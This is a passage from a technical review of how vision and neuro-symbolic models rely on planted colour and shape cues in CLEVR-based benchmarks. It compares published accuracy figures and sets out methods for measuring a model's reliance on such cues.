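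Other explanations are possible. CLEVR-Hans7 has more than twice as many training images, and its additional rules require the network to count objects, locate them and recognise cylinders. It also has no obvious default class for leftover images. Stammer and colleagues report no experiment that separates these explanations. One way to test them would be to train on all seven classes while keeping large grey cubes out of classes 2 to 7. If the authors' explanation is right, accuracy on class 1 should fall back towards 12%.

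The other two cues had little effect on the CNN's accuracy. It scored 88% on the class with the metal sphere and 87% on the class with the cyan cube, slightly below its 91% to 95% on the three new classes whose images don't change between training and test. A model that recognised the cyan cube class only by the presence of a cyan cube would get about a third of that class right if the three shapes were equally common. The neuro-symbolic model scored 78% on this class, lower than the CNN, although it did better overall.

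### Results from 2025

Two later groups trained several models on CLEVR-Hans without a remedy aimed at the cue. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet18 (smaller than the ResNet34), a classifier that uses Slot Attention, and the group's own system, OCEAN, in which two networks take turns selecting objects from the scene until both predict the same class with enough confidence. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reran the original neuro-symbolic model and compared it with four others, two of which use symbolic reasoning. OC-NAL learns logical rules from a few examples, and the group's own SAA-CBR compares a scene with stored cases.

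Both groups used the validation images to measure accuracy with the cue in place.

| Model | Source | CLEVR-Hans3, cue fixed | CLEVR-Hans3, randomised | CLEVR-Hans7, cue fixed | CLEVR-Hans7, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Teoh and colleagues | 93.11% | 60.93% | 90.32% | 83.54% |
| Slot-based classifier | Teoh and colleagues | 87.90% | 88.76% | 85.34% | 86.39% |
| OCEAN | Teoh and colleagues | 78.50% | 52.58% | 77.64% | 70.15% |
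| Original neuro-symbolic model | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 98.86% | 82.43% | 96.00%* | 91.29%* |
| ResNet18 | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 59.02% | 48.71% | 30.96%* | 29.44%* |
| Slot Attention with a simple classifier | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 55.00% | 52.97% | 62.90%* | 58.33%* |
| OC-NAL | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 66.87% | 68.76% | 15.57%* | 15.75%* |
| SAA-CBR | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 75.59% | 75.13% | 62.16%* | 62.87%* |

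De Olim Gaul and colleagues included only six classes. They left out the class with the cyan cube, where the rule depends on one object being in front of others.

The original result replicates well. The rerun of the neuro-symbolic model is within one point of the 2021 figures in all four columns, although the CLEVR-Hans7 columns have one class fewer. Teoh's ResNet18 also shows the same pattern as the CNN, falling 32 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 7 on CLEVR-Hans7.

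A small fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. De Olim Gaul and colleagues see the steady scores of OC-NAL and SAA-CBR as a sign that symbolic reasoning learns more general rules. For OC-NAL the evidence is weak. Its scores of 15.57% and 15.75% on the modified CLEVR-Hans7 are below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six classes, so they only show that it learned next to nothing on that dataset. Its 67% on CLEVR-Hans3 is no better than the score of a model that always gets class 1 wrong and the other two classes right. Such a model would show no fall either, because it would have no accuracy on class 1 to lose.

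The same problem affects their ResNet18, which fell by just 10 points on CLEVR-Hans3. It scored 59% even with the cue in place, compared with 93% for the ResNet18 of Teoh and colleagues, so it had probably not learned the task well enough for the fall to be good evidence of the cue's effect.

Teoh's slot-based classifier is the most interesting exception. It scored 88.76% on the randomised images of CLEVR-Hans3, so it must have classified at least 66% of class 1 correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the other two classes. It therefore can't require a grey cube. But Teoh and colleagues report no spread across runs, and a similar model trained by de Olim Gaul's group reached only 53%, so the result needs repeating before anyone credits the architecture.

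It also casts doubt on Teoh's explanation for OCEAN's fall of 26 points, that Slot Attention mixes colour, size and shape within its description of each object. The slot-based classifier receives descriptions from the same kind of module, and its accuracy doesn't fall. The way OCEAN selects objects may be a more likely cause. Its networks reached an answer for CLEVR-Hans3 after about two selections on average, so they might stop as soon as they have selected the grey cube, though the published scores don't test this.

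A model can also avoid the cue because its designers supplied the right concepts in advance. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that NEUMANN, a system that learns logical rules, avoids the planted cues in CLEVR-Hans. NEUMANN uses carefully designed background knowledge and a Slot Attention module trained on CLEVR. The original neuro-symbolic model's object recognition was trained similarly, but the model still relied on grey, so NEUMANN's background knowledge or the way it learns rules may well explain the different result.

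### A cue that changes from task to task

The cue in CLEVR-Hans stays the same throughout training. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConCon, a dataset in which the cue changes. Each image shows four CLEVR objects, and the question is always whether the scene contains a sphere and a small cube. The training data are split into three tasks. In the first, every positive image (one where the answer is yes) also contains a blue object, and no negative image does. The cue is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third. A separate set of images follows only the true rule.

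ConCon has two versions. In the *disjoint* version, a cue never appears outside the positive images of its own task. In the *strict* version, the other two cues can appear in any image of a task. The difference determines which rules fit all three tasks together.

On the disjoint images, the rule "yes if anything is blue, metal or large" is always right, so a model can answer correctly without finding the sphere and the small cube. On images without a planted cue, the rule scores about 50%. About 99.8% of scenes of four random objects contain something blue, metal or large, so a model using the rule would answer yes to almost everything.

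With the strict images, the cues contradict each other. A blue object means yes in the first task but can appear in negative images of the second. Write *g* for the true rule, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ for the three cues, and *r* for the rule a model learns. Busch and colleagues show that if *r* is right on all three tasks, then

*g* and (*c*₁ or *c*₂ or *c*₃) ⇒ *r* ⇒ *g* or (*c*₁ and *c*₂ and *c*₃).

The model must answer yes when the true rule holds and at least one cue is present. It can answer yes without the true rule only if all three cues are present. A model could therefore fit the training images and still learn a wrong rule. By a rough count, over a third of random four-object scenes contain a blue, a metal and a large object, so a model that answered yes to all such scenes would score only about 82% on images without a planted cue. But its rule would be the true rule plus an exception,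 and Busch and colleagues expect a network to learn the true rule instead because it is simpler.

They trained a ResNet-18 and the neuro-symbolic model from CLEVR-Hans in several ways. These are their scores on the images without a planted cue, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Disjoint, ResNet-18 | Disjoint, neuro-symbolic | Strict, ResNet-18 | Strict, neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
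| All three tasks together | 50.0% | 50.7% | 95.7% | 70.8% |
| One task after another, keeping earlier images | 49.9% | 50.8% | 72.6% | 69.9% |
| One task after another, dropping earlier images | 48.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8% |

Busch and colleagues also trained both models directly on images without a planted cue, to check that they could learn the true rule. The ResNet-18 scored 96.96% and the neuro-symbolic model 80.33%. These results make the other scores much easier to interpret. For example, the neuro-symbolic model's 70.8% is only about 10 points below its score when trained without a cue. CLEVR-Hans has no published comparison of this kind.

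On the strict images, the ResNet-18 came within about a point of that comparison when it trained on all three tasks together, even though each task had a perfect cue. It also had the advantage of 18,000 training images, compared with 6,000 without a cue. On the disjoint images, the same network did no better than guessing. Several different cues in the training data therefore help only if each cue also appears in images where it gives the wrong answer.

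The order of training also mattered. The ResNet-18 scored 72.6% when it was trained on the strict tasks one after another, even though it kept all the earlier images and finished with the same data. Busch and colleagues call this "insidious" confounding, because the cue lowers accuracy only when the tasks arrive in sequence. They acknowledge that the network had also partly memorised its training images. By the end, its accuracy was over 99% on those images but only 86% to 91% on new images from the same three tasks, where the cues still worked. The 23-point gap between the two ways of training therefore overstates the effect of the cues.

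## Swapping colours or withholding colour-shape pairs

When a test randomises the cue, as in CLEVR-Hans, some images still match the training association by chance. A stricter test uses only **held-out pairs**, which are colour-shape combinations that never occur in training. If red and cube are a held-out pair, for example, the training images include red objects and cubes but no red cubes.

Researchers create held-out pairs by exchanging the colours of two shapes or by removing one pair at a time. In both cases, a low score may mean either that the model used colour to decide the shape or that it cannot recognise an object it was not trained on.

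### CLEVR-CoGenT

Johnson and colleagues published the best-known swapped split, CLEVR-CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test), with the original CLEVR. Its two conditions differ only in the colours of the cubes and cylinders.

| Shape | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinder | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow |
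| Sphere | all eight | all eight |

Models train on condition A, which has 70,000 training images and 700,000 questions, and are then tested on each condition. Condition A contains 16 of the 24 colour-shape pairs, and the other eight appear only in condition B.

The spheres are a built-in control. If a model does worse on the cubes in condition B but just as well on the spheres, the new colour-shape combinations must be the cause, because nothing else about the images has changed.

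The spheres also prevent a pure colour rule from fitting the training data. If the three shapes are equally common, two thirds of the grey objects in condition A are cubes and one third are spheres. But a rule that recognises spheres by shape and distinguishes cubes from cylinders by colour fits perfectly. This rule would correctly classify every object in condition A but only the spheres in condition B.

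In CLEVR-Hans the model sorts whole scenes into classes, whereas in CoGenT it answers questions such as "What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?" Researchers can therefore use CoGenT to check whether the model's answers about colour depend on shape, and whether its answers about shape depend on colour.

Johnson and colleagues got their clearest results from CNN+LSTM+SA, a model that processes the image with a convolutional network and the question with a recurrent network (the LSTM), and uses spatial attention to give more weight to the relevant parts of the image. Its accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in condition A to 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on questions about their material fell only from 90% to 81%, and its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed. The other models also did much worse on the colour of cubes and cylinders,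 but showed no gap on material. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models had learned strong biases about which colours objects have.

Despite its bias, the attention model must have used the visible colour for at least half of the questions, because a model that always gave a cube one of its four training colours would score 0% in condition B.

Part of the bias could come from the wording of the questions. In condition A, the word "cube" in a colour question narrows the answer to four colours. A model that didn't use the image could guess among those four and score 25% instead of 12.5%, but the same guesses would score 0% in condition B.

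### Shape depended on colour, but colour hardly depended on shape

Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, found almost the opposite pattern. Their model, TbD-net, builds a network for each question from small modules, such as one that finds cubes and another that finds brown objects. Each of these modules produces a mask showing where in the image it found its objects, so shape and colour can be checked separately.

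After training on condition A, TbD-net answered 98.8% of the questions in condition A correctly and 75.4% in condition B. Mascharka and colleagues then measured how often it identified the shape and the colour of an object correctly.

| Property | Pairs from condition A | Pairs from condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 0.84 |

They illustrate this with one image. The cube module found the grey and blue cubes but missed a cyan one, and it put some attention on a brown cylinder. It may have missed the cyan cube because the object was unfamiliar. Its attention to the brown cylinder is better evidence that it used colour, because every brown object in training was a cube or a sphere. The module for brown objects, by contrast, found both the brown sphere and the brown cylinder.

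The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Johnson and colleagues reported separate scores for colour and material questions but not for shape, so their model may have had the same trouble with shape. The difference in colour accuracy still needs explaining, since it fell by 34 points in one model and by only 7 in the other.

One possible reason is that a model has to find the cube before it can report its colour. If it overlooks a red cube and describes another object, it will get the colour wrong even if it sees colours perfectly. The material questions also require the model to find the object, so they can be used to estimate roughly how often this happened. There are only two materials, so an answer about the wrong object would still be right about half the time. A fall from 90% to 81% would then mean that the model described the wrong object in about 22% of cases. That would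 lower accuracy on the colour questions by 16 to 19 points, depending on whether the wrong object sometimes has the right colour, and so could account for about half of the 34 points.

The rest may come from how the two models use the question. In CNN+LSTM+SA, the question and the image both feed into the layers that choose the answer, so the word "cube" can push the answer towards the colours that cubes had in training. In TbD-net, the module that reports a colour receives only image features and a mask, not the word "cube". Neither group tested this explanation. One could test it by replacing "cube" with "thing" wherever the question would still identify a single object.

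There is also reason to expect shape recognition to suffer more than colour recognition. If the shapes in condition A are equally common, and so are the colours within each palette, colour and shape share two thirds of a bit of mutual information. That is 42% of the uncertainty about shape, which has three values, but only 22% of the uncertainty about colour, which has eight. Colour is therefore more useful for guessing shape than the reverse. Colour was also the easiest feature for networks to learn in the experiments of Scimeca's group, so a network has less need to infer it from shape.

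### Recognising shapes in greyscale

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested a system, NS-VQA, whose errors are easier to trace. One part turns the image into a list of objects with their shape, colour, size, material and position. Another turns the question into a short program, which ordinary code then runs on the list.

Their comparison includes the earlier models. Among them are IEP, which also assembles a network from modules, and FiLM, which uses the question to adjust the layers of an image network. These are the scores after training on condition A, over all types of question:

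| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM+SA | 80.3% | 68.7% | 11.6 |
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% | 22.9 |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 19.5 |
| TbD-net | 98.8% | 75.4% | 23.4 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% | 35.9 |
| NS-VQA, shapes recognised in greyscale | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

NS-VQA had the best score in condition A and the worst in condition B. The overall scores also greatly understate the harm, because many questions don't depend on the shape of a cube or cylinder. TbD-net still answered three quarters of the questions in condition B correctly, although it identified the shape of only about a fifth of the objects with held-out pairs.

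Yi and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy to the part that recognises attributes, which had learned to classify shape by colour. When they trained this part on the ordinary CLEVR images, in which every shape appears in every colour, the whole system scored 99.7% in condition B, even though the parts that handle the questions had been trained only on condition A.

In the greyscale version, a separate network recognised the shapes without colour. It reached 98.4% without any training images from condition B. Outline and shading are therefore enough to tell the shapes apart, but the original network had not used them.

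This result doesn't show whether the original network relied on colour or failed on unfamiliar objects, because removing the colour removes both problems. In greyscale, a red cube looks much like a grey cube, so it is no longer unfamiliar.

The system's design may also have contributed. According to the appendix, the object detector for ordinary CLEVR images has 48 output classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube". Sixteen of these classes would have no examples in condition A. If NS-VQA took its labels from a detector of this kind, it could not have learned to report a red rubber cube, no matter how good its visual perception was.

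A further experiment fits the colour explanation better. Yi and colleagues took the attribute network trained on 4,000 images from condition A and trained it further on 1,000 images from condition B. Its score rose to 98.9% in condition B but fell to 64.9% in condition A, nearly the reverse of before. The network had already learned to recognise grey cubes in the first round. It seems to have exchanged one colour rule for the other, although networks often lose earlier skills when they train on new data. When the second round included images from both conditions, the scores were 99.6% and 99.0%.

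### Withholding one pair at a time

CoGenT has a single training set with eight held-out colour-shape pairs. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) also object in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* that CoGenT restricts only the images, so the training questions can still mention a red cube. Since no training image contains one, the correct answer to "Are there any red cubes?" would always be no, and a model could learn to answer no whenever a question mentions red cubes.

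Their own dataset, CLEVR-HOPE (for Held-Out Pair Evaluation), has 29 held-out pairs. These include pairs such as large and rubber as well as pairs of colour and shape. Each has its own training set of about 62,000 images and 560,000 questions, with the pair removed from both. Each also has four test sets. For the pair "rubber cylinder", they are:

| Test set | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| complex-IID | ordinary scenes without rubber cylinders | ordinary questions that never mention the pair |
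| complex-OOD | ordinary scenes with at least one rubber cylinder | ordinary questions that mention the pair |
| minimal-IID | a single object | whether it has some other combination of material and shape |
| minimal-OOD | a single object | whether it is a rubber cylinder |

The IID (in distribution) sets contain familiar pairs, and the OOD (out of distribution) sets contain unfamiliar ones. The minimal sets test recognition alone, without other objects or a long question. In minimal-OOD, each image of a rubber cylinder comes with three similar images in which the material, the shape or both differ, so a model that always answers no scores 75%.

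Berlot-Attwell and colleagues mainly tested LXMERT, a transformer that processes images and text together. They subtracted its accuracy on familiar pairs from its accuracy on the held-out pair. More training data did not close this gap, which levelled off at 5 to 6 points on the complex sets. But it varied greatly with the number of combinations that the two attributes can form, which they call attribute diversity. These are the results for the version of LXMERT that they trained from scratch:

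| Attribute diversity | Example of a held-out pair | Gap, 200,000 questions | Gap, 560,000 questions | Association created by withholding the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | large, rubber | −12.0 points | −13.8 points | 0.25 bits |
| 6 | rubber, cylinder | −8.5 points | −9.3 points | 0.17 bits |
| 16 | large, cyan | −2.6 points | −1.8 points | 0.06 bits |
| 24 | cyan, cylinder | −1.4 points | −0.7 points | 0.05 bits |

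With 25,000 questions, the gaps were much smaller, between about zero and 2.4 points, but only because the model answered about half the questions correctly for every kind of pair.

For some pairs, more training data made recognition worse. LXMERT scored 91.9% on the minimal test for rubber cylinders after training on 200,000 questions, but 80.4% after 560,000, which is only 5 points better than always answering no.

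Withholding a colour-shape pair from training reduced accuracy only slightly. An LXMERT trained without grey cubes answered 93.6% of the complex questions about them correctly, compared with 95.0% for familiar pairs, and scored 99.7% on the minimal test. LXMERT relies on an object detector pretrained on photographs, so even the version trained from scratch had some help with new combinations.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think the trend arises because a model that sees many combinations of two attributes learns how they combine and can apply this to a new combination. The least varied attribute pairs all involve size and material, which might be harder, so they ran a second experiment with colour and shape only. The training images contained 4, 8, 16 or 24 different colour-shape combinations, and the gap was again larger when there were fewer combinations.

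The last column of the table, which gives the mutual information between the two attributes in training if the remaining pairs are equally common, suggests another possible explanation. Withholding a pair always creates some association, because two attributes can be independent only if every combination of their values occurs. The association is considerable for size and material, which have only four combinations. If no large object is rubber, every large object is metal and every rubber object is small, so a model can infer material from size. Withholding cyan cylinders creates a weaker association, because cyan objects can still be cubes or spheres and every other colour occurs with all three shapes.

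The gap grows as the association gets stronger throughout the table, so LXMERT's errors may come partly from following a cue that the design introduced. The second experiment doesn't rule this out, since reducing 24 combinations to four also ties colour much more closely to shape. Both explanations may be right, and no published result distinguishes between them.

### More images or more combinations

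*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varies the amount of data and the number of feature combinations separately. It uses several image datasets with two features each, such as colour and digit. Each feature has *n* values, and each value appears with *k* values of the other feature during training. If *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, every colour occurs with only one digit, as in the fixed associations of the earlier sections.

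In this setting, quadrupling the number of training images still left accuracy 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. With two combinations per value, accuracy fell by about 78 points for digits in coloured MNIST, but by only 3 points for orientation in a set of simple shapes. Accuracy improved as the training images covered more combinations. Even the low scores overstate performance, because Uselis and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the test set.

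They also checked whether the networks had failed to extract the features or had extracted them but used them incorrectly. Like Hermann and Lampinen, they trained a new linear classifier on each frozen network, using images of every combination. If the new classifier succeeds, the information must have been in the features.

| Share of combinations in training | New classifier | Original network on unseen combinations |
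|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | below 80% | at chance |
| about 25% to 75% | close to 100% | about 60% to 80% |
| above 75% | close to 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, a network's features distinguish the objects, but its answers are often wrong. CoGenT's training set contains 16 of the 24 colour-shape pairs (67%), which would put it in this range. The comparison is approximate because the images and networks differ.

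At the top of the range, the features of a combination are close to the sum of one part for each attribute. If *u* stands for the features of an object, then

*u*(red cube) ≈ *u*(red sphere) − *u*(grey sphere) + *u*(grey cube).

A network with this structure can handle a red cube without having been shown one. Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the sums are exact and the parts sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. The three objects on the right of the formula all occur in CoGenT's condition A. Spheres appear in both palettes, so the training images contain what a network would need to infer the held-out pairs. Networks pretrained on large photograph collections, such as CLIP and DINOv2, only partly have this structure. They did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, but they still improved when they were shown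 more combinations.

The phrase "unseen combination" can also describe a much weaker test. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses *CLEVR* scenes that contain two objects in one of 192 combinations, 19 of which appear only in the test. This split withholds combinations of whole objects, so the training set can leave out scenes that pair a blue cube with a green sphere but still include blue cubes with other objects.

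### Following the colour or failing on an unfamiliar object

One architecture has been tested both ways. Yi and colleagues call it IEP, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call it Tensor-NMN. On CoGenT, with eight held-out pairs, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. On CLEVR-HOPE, with only cyan cylinders withheld, it scored 90.4% on the complex questions for both familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

An unfamiliar colour-shape pair is therefore not enough to make this model fail. It had trouble when the training images tied whole groups of colours to shapes. This is the best evidence that CoGenT's low scores come largely from the association, but it covers only one such pair. The CLEVR-HOPE training set also contained more combinations and left the pair out of the questions.

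A direct comparison needs a second training set of the same size, in which red cubes are still missing but red cylinders and red spheres are equally common, so that red no longer predicts a single shape. All other colours would occur with all three shapes. The researcher would train one copy of the model on this set and another on condition A, then show both copies single red cubes and ask for the shape.

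| Answers after condition A | Answers after the second training set | Likely cause of the failure on CoGenT |
|---|---|---|
| mostly "cylinder" | mostly "cube" | the model followed the colour |
| mostly wrong | mostly wrong | unclear, but possibly the unfamiliar pair |

The second row stays unclear because red is still evidence against "cube" in both training sets. The method of Uselis and colleagues would help here. If a new classifier can't identify the shape of red cubes from the frozen features, the network's features don't represent that shape properly. If it can, the features are adequate and the fault lies in how the network turns them into an answer. The new classifier is trained on red cubes, so its success doesn't mean that the original network could have recognised them.

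Testing whether a model can tell if two objects are the same avoids the association from the start. *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018), by Kim, Ricci and Serre, combined this task with left-out colour-shape items. If every item in the training images appears equally often in "same" and "different" pairs, no colour predicts the answer, so a failure on a left-out item can't come from following colour, though it can come from the difficulty of the task itself. According to *SpatialSim*, a later work on comparing arrangements of objects, Kim's group found that ordinary convolutional networks and relation networks, which compare objects in pairs, had difficulty learning "same" and "different" at all, but less so when the network received each shape as a separate input. Left-out items are therefore informative only if the model has already learned to compare familiar ones.

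CoGenT can also be criticised as too easy. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) notes that CLEVR has only 96 kinds of object. In CoGenT, a model has to tell apart three shapes with clean outlines, and the held-out pairs involve only two of them. NS-VQA needed little more than greyscale images to pass, and its designers already knew that colour was the problem. A high score in condition B is therefore weak evidence that a model can separate shape from colour in photographs, where a category can include many different outlines. The low scores are harder to excuse, because these models failed on shapes that a network can recognise almost perfectly without colour.

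## Measuring how far a model relies on the cue

Researchers usually measure reliance as the gap between a model's accuracy on the confounded split and its accuracy on the randomised split. For CLEVR-Hans, Stammer and colleagues consider it "fair to assume" that a model has focused on the cue if it does well on the confounded validation images and badly on the test images. That is reasonable for CLEVR-Hans, but the size of the gap also depends on how many colours the test uses, how hard its images are and which version of the model the researcher tests.

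### Aligned and conflicting accuracy

Since a randomised split still contains some aligned images, its overall score mixes two different results. Here is an invented example. A model has scored 99% on the confounded split. Its randomised split has 1,000 images in eight equally common colours, so 125 are aligned and 875 are conflicting. The model gets 99% of the aligned images right and 60% of the conflicting ones:

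0.125 × 99% + 0.875 × 60% = 64.9%.

The gap is 34 points, but accuracy on images with the "wrong" colour is 39 points lower. The aligned images hide the rest, because a model that follows colour gets them right. If the cue has *k* equally common values, and the aligned images are as easy as the confounded split, then

gap = (1 − 1/*k*) × (aligned accuracy − conflicting accuracy).

With a two-valued cue such as material, the same two accuracies would give a gap of only 19.5 points. Gaps for different cues are therefore hard to compare unless each of the two groups of images has its own score. Separating the groups takes no extra work with CLEVR scenes.

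The 60% is an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 3 points either way for 875 images (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 875)). With 100 images, the interval would be nearly 10 points either way. The aligned group is also small, but a researcher can add unseen images from the confounded split, because every image in that split is aligned.

### A simple estimate of reliance

Suppose that a model follows the cue on a share *r* of the images and ignores it on the rest. Following the cue always gives the wrong answer on a conflicting image, so the model can be right only on the remaining share, 1 − *r*. If it is as accurate on that share as it is on aligned images, then

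conflicting accuracy = (1 − *r*) × aligned accuracy,

and so

*r* = 1 − (conflicting accuracy / aligned accuracy).

In the invented example, *r* = 1 − 0.60/0.99, or about 0.39. Dividing by the aligned accuracy accounts for mistakes unrelated to the cue, such as overlooking a half-hidden cube.

Like the share *s* estimated for the coloured digits, *r* is only a summary, because real networks mix both kinds of evidence.

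Following the cue doesn't always give the wrong answer on a conflicting image. It does when each digit has its own colour, because the colour then indicates a wrong digit, but a red cube in CLEVR-Hans3 doesn't indicate any class. If the model guessed among the three classes whenever it didn't find grey, about a third of those guesses would be right, and the same accuracies would imply an *r* of about 0.59.

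The formula also assumes that aligned images are equally difficult whether or not the model follows the cue. If following the cue always succeeds on aligned images, the right estimate is aligned accuracy minus conflicting accuracy. The two formulas nearly agree when aligned accuracy is close to 100%, but with 70% aligned accuracy and 42% conflicting accuracy, the first gives 0.40 and the second 0.28. For a weak model, it's better to report the two accuracies and leave *r* out.

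The neuro-symbolic model from CLEVR-Hans3 averaged 52.98% on class 1, the class with the grey cube. If an eighth of the test cubes are grey and the model gets all of those right, its conflicting accuracy is (0.5298 − 0.125)/0.875, or 46%, and *r* is about 0.54. The standard deviation across runs was 9.60 points. A score that much higher would give an *r* of about 0.43, and a score that much lower would give about 0.65.

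### Adding a control model

A low score on conflicting images may mean only that those images are hard. Some colours might make a cube's edges difficult to see, for example, which would lower a model's score even if colour had never predicted the answer. To check for this, a researcher can train a control model on the same number of images with colours assigned at random, then test both models on both splits. The numbers below are invented, and each control model represents a different possible outcome.

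| Model | Tested with the association | Tested without it | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the association | 99% | 65% | 34 |
| Control model, outcome A | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| Control model, outcome B | 95% | 67% | 28 |

Subtracting the control model's fall leaves 32 points in outcome A and 6 in outcome B. In outcome A, the association in the training data accounts for nearly all of the first model's fall. In outcome B, most of the fall would have happened without that association, and a researcher who had tested only the first model would have blamed colour for a fall caused mostly by the images.

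The 32 points may still include some trouble with unfamiliar colour-shape pairs, since only the control model trained on red cubes. A control model also has to learn the task for the comparison to be useful. If it scored 55% on both splits, we would learn little about the cue, because even a model with no reason to use colour couldn't find the answer.

### Recolouring one object

With artificial scenes, a researcher can change the colour of a single object. The program renders a scene with a large grey cube, then renders it again with a red cube and everything else the same, including the small random shifts of the lights and the camera. The correct answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answer comes from the colour. The measure of reliance is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes.

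This share can reveal reliance that does not show up in accuracy. In another invented example, a model sees 500 such pairs. Recolouring turns 80 right answers into wrong ones and 70 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, yet recolouring changes the answer in 30% of the pairs.

Some answers would change after any small alteration, so the test needs a baseline. The researcher can recolour an object unrelated to the rule and count the changed answers again. *Stable but Wrong* made a similar comparison with its patch, using networks trained without the misleading association.

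It also helps to record the new answer. If recolouring a 4 in the training colour of the 7s changes the network's answer to "seven", the network is relying on the colour. If the answer changes to another digit, the unfamiliar combination of colour and shape may have caused the error. In CLEVR-Hans, one could turn a large red cube grey in a scene that has no large cylinder and belongs to another class. A switch to class 1 would show that the grey cube can be enough for that answer without the cylinder, which the ordinary test images can't show as directly.

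### Model selection, seeds and averages

All of these measurements describe one trained version of a model, and the choice of version can change the result. Stammer and colleagues chose the version with the lowest loss on confounded validation images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network's accuracy on confounded validation images rises from 99.2% after 20 passes through the data to 99.5% after 60, while its accuracy on conflicting images falls from 55% to 35%. Choosing by validation accuracy would favour the later version, even though it is 20 points worse on conflicting images and only 0.3 points better on confounded ones.

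*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling changed test conditions is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose which version of the model to use. It compares choosing by performance on data like the training data, on a training condition held back for the purpose, and on data from the test condition. The second option isn't possible with CLEVR-Hans, which has only one training condition.

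Choosing a model using randomised images shows how well it can do when someone already knows the cue and has images that contradict it. Choosing one using confounded images is closer to the situation of a researcher who hasn't noticed the cue. Either can be a sensible experiment, provided that the report states which kind of images was used for choosing and that the test images are separate from them.

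Random starting weights matter more here than in ordinary tests, because under a fixed association two runs can end up with different rules. The neuro-symbolic model averaged 52.98% on class 1 over Stammer and colleagues' five runs. With 750 test images in the class, the sampling error within one run is under 4 points, but a 95% interval for the average over runs extends about 12 points either way, from 41% to 65%. Narrowing that interval would require more runs, since adding test images would hardly change it.

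Averaging over classes hides this variation as well as the errors. The same model's accuracy over all three classes had a standard deviation of only 3.09 points. Nearly all the instability is in the class with the grey cube, where a spread of 9.60 points would by itself give the three-class average a spread of 3.2. The average also understates reliance on the cue. Putting the model's overall validation and test scores into the formula for *r* gives 0.17, less than a third of the estimate for class 1 alone.

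### Heat maps

Grad-CAM's heat maps look the same whether the model uses colour or shape, both for a grey cube and for the misread zero.

When Stammer and colleagues tried to correct their convolutional network, its heat maps alone didn't distinguish success from failure. They added a training penalty for differences between the network's heat maps and masks of the objects in the true rule. Afterwards the maps highlighted the right objects, but accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%, and accuracy on class 1 was still 12% in the published confusion matrix. The network was now using the large cube and the large cylinder, but presumably still required the cube to be grey. On CLEVR-Hans7 the same training raised class 1 accuracy from 43% to 73%, so directing a network to the right objects can help.

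An explanation can separate colour from shape if the model itself does, as the neuro-symbolic model does in the stage that chooses the class. Stammer and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to this stage. The method starts with every input at zero, raises them all together to their real values, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way. If *z* is the list of inputs and *g* the output for a class, the importance of input *j* is

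IG*ⱼ* = *zⱼ* × ∫₀¹ ∂*g*(α*z*)/∂*zⱼ* dα.

Each property, including "grey", now has its own importance value. Stammer and colleagues compared these values with the properties that the true rules require. The total error was 6.57 for class 1, 4.58 for class 2 and 3.81 for class 3. The larger error for class 1 is consistent with a model that relies on grey, although the totals cover every property and don't isolate colour.

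A list of the concepts important to a model is only as reliable as its labels. TbD-net's module for finding cubes seemed to depend partly on colour, so an explanation that listed "cube" as important would look correct but hide the colour cue.

### What a small gap leaves open

A model may show a small gap because, like OC-NAL on CLEVR-Hans7, it had almost no accuracy to lose. The aligned score and a control model help with this problem. The model may also rely on a cue that the test didn't change, and testing more cues helps with that. Less obviously, the model may answer correctly on both splits while misidentifying the properties that lead to those answers.

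Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a **reasoning shortcut** in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They study models in which a network extracts concepts from an image and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. The network is usually trained only on whether the answer is correct, so if the rule is "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", it can mistake every pedestrian for a red light and still stop every time.

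Digits give a more exact example. Suppose that a model learns to add from just two examples, a 4 and a 5 that make 9 and a 3 and a 2 that make 5. It can read the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, and both sums still come out right. The training objective can't prevent this, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the sets of concepts that produce it:

*P*(answer | image) = Σ *P*(concepts | image), over all concepts that give that answer.

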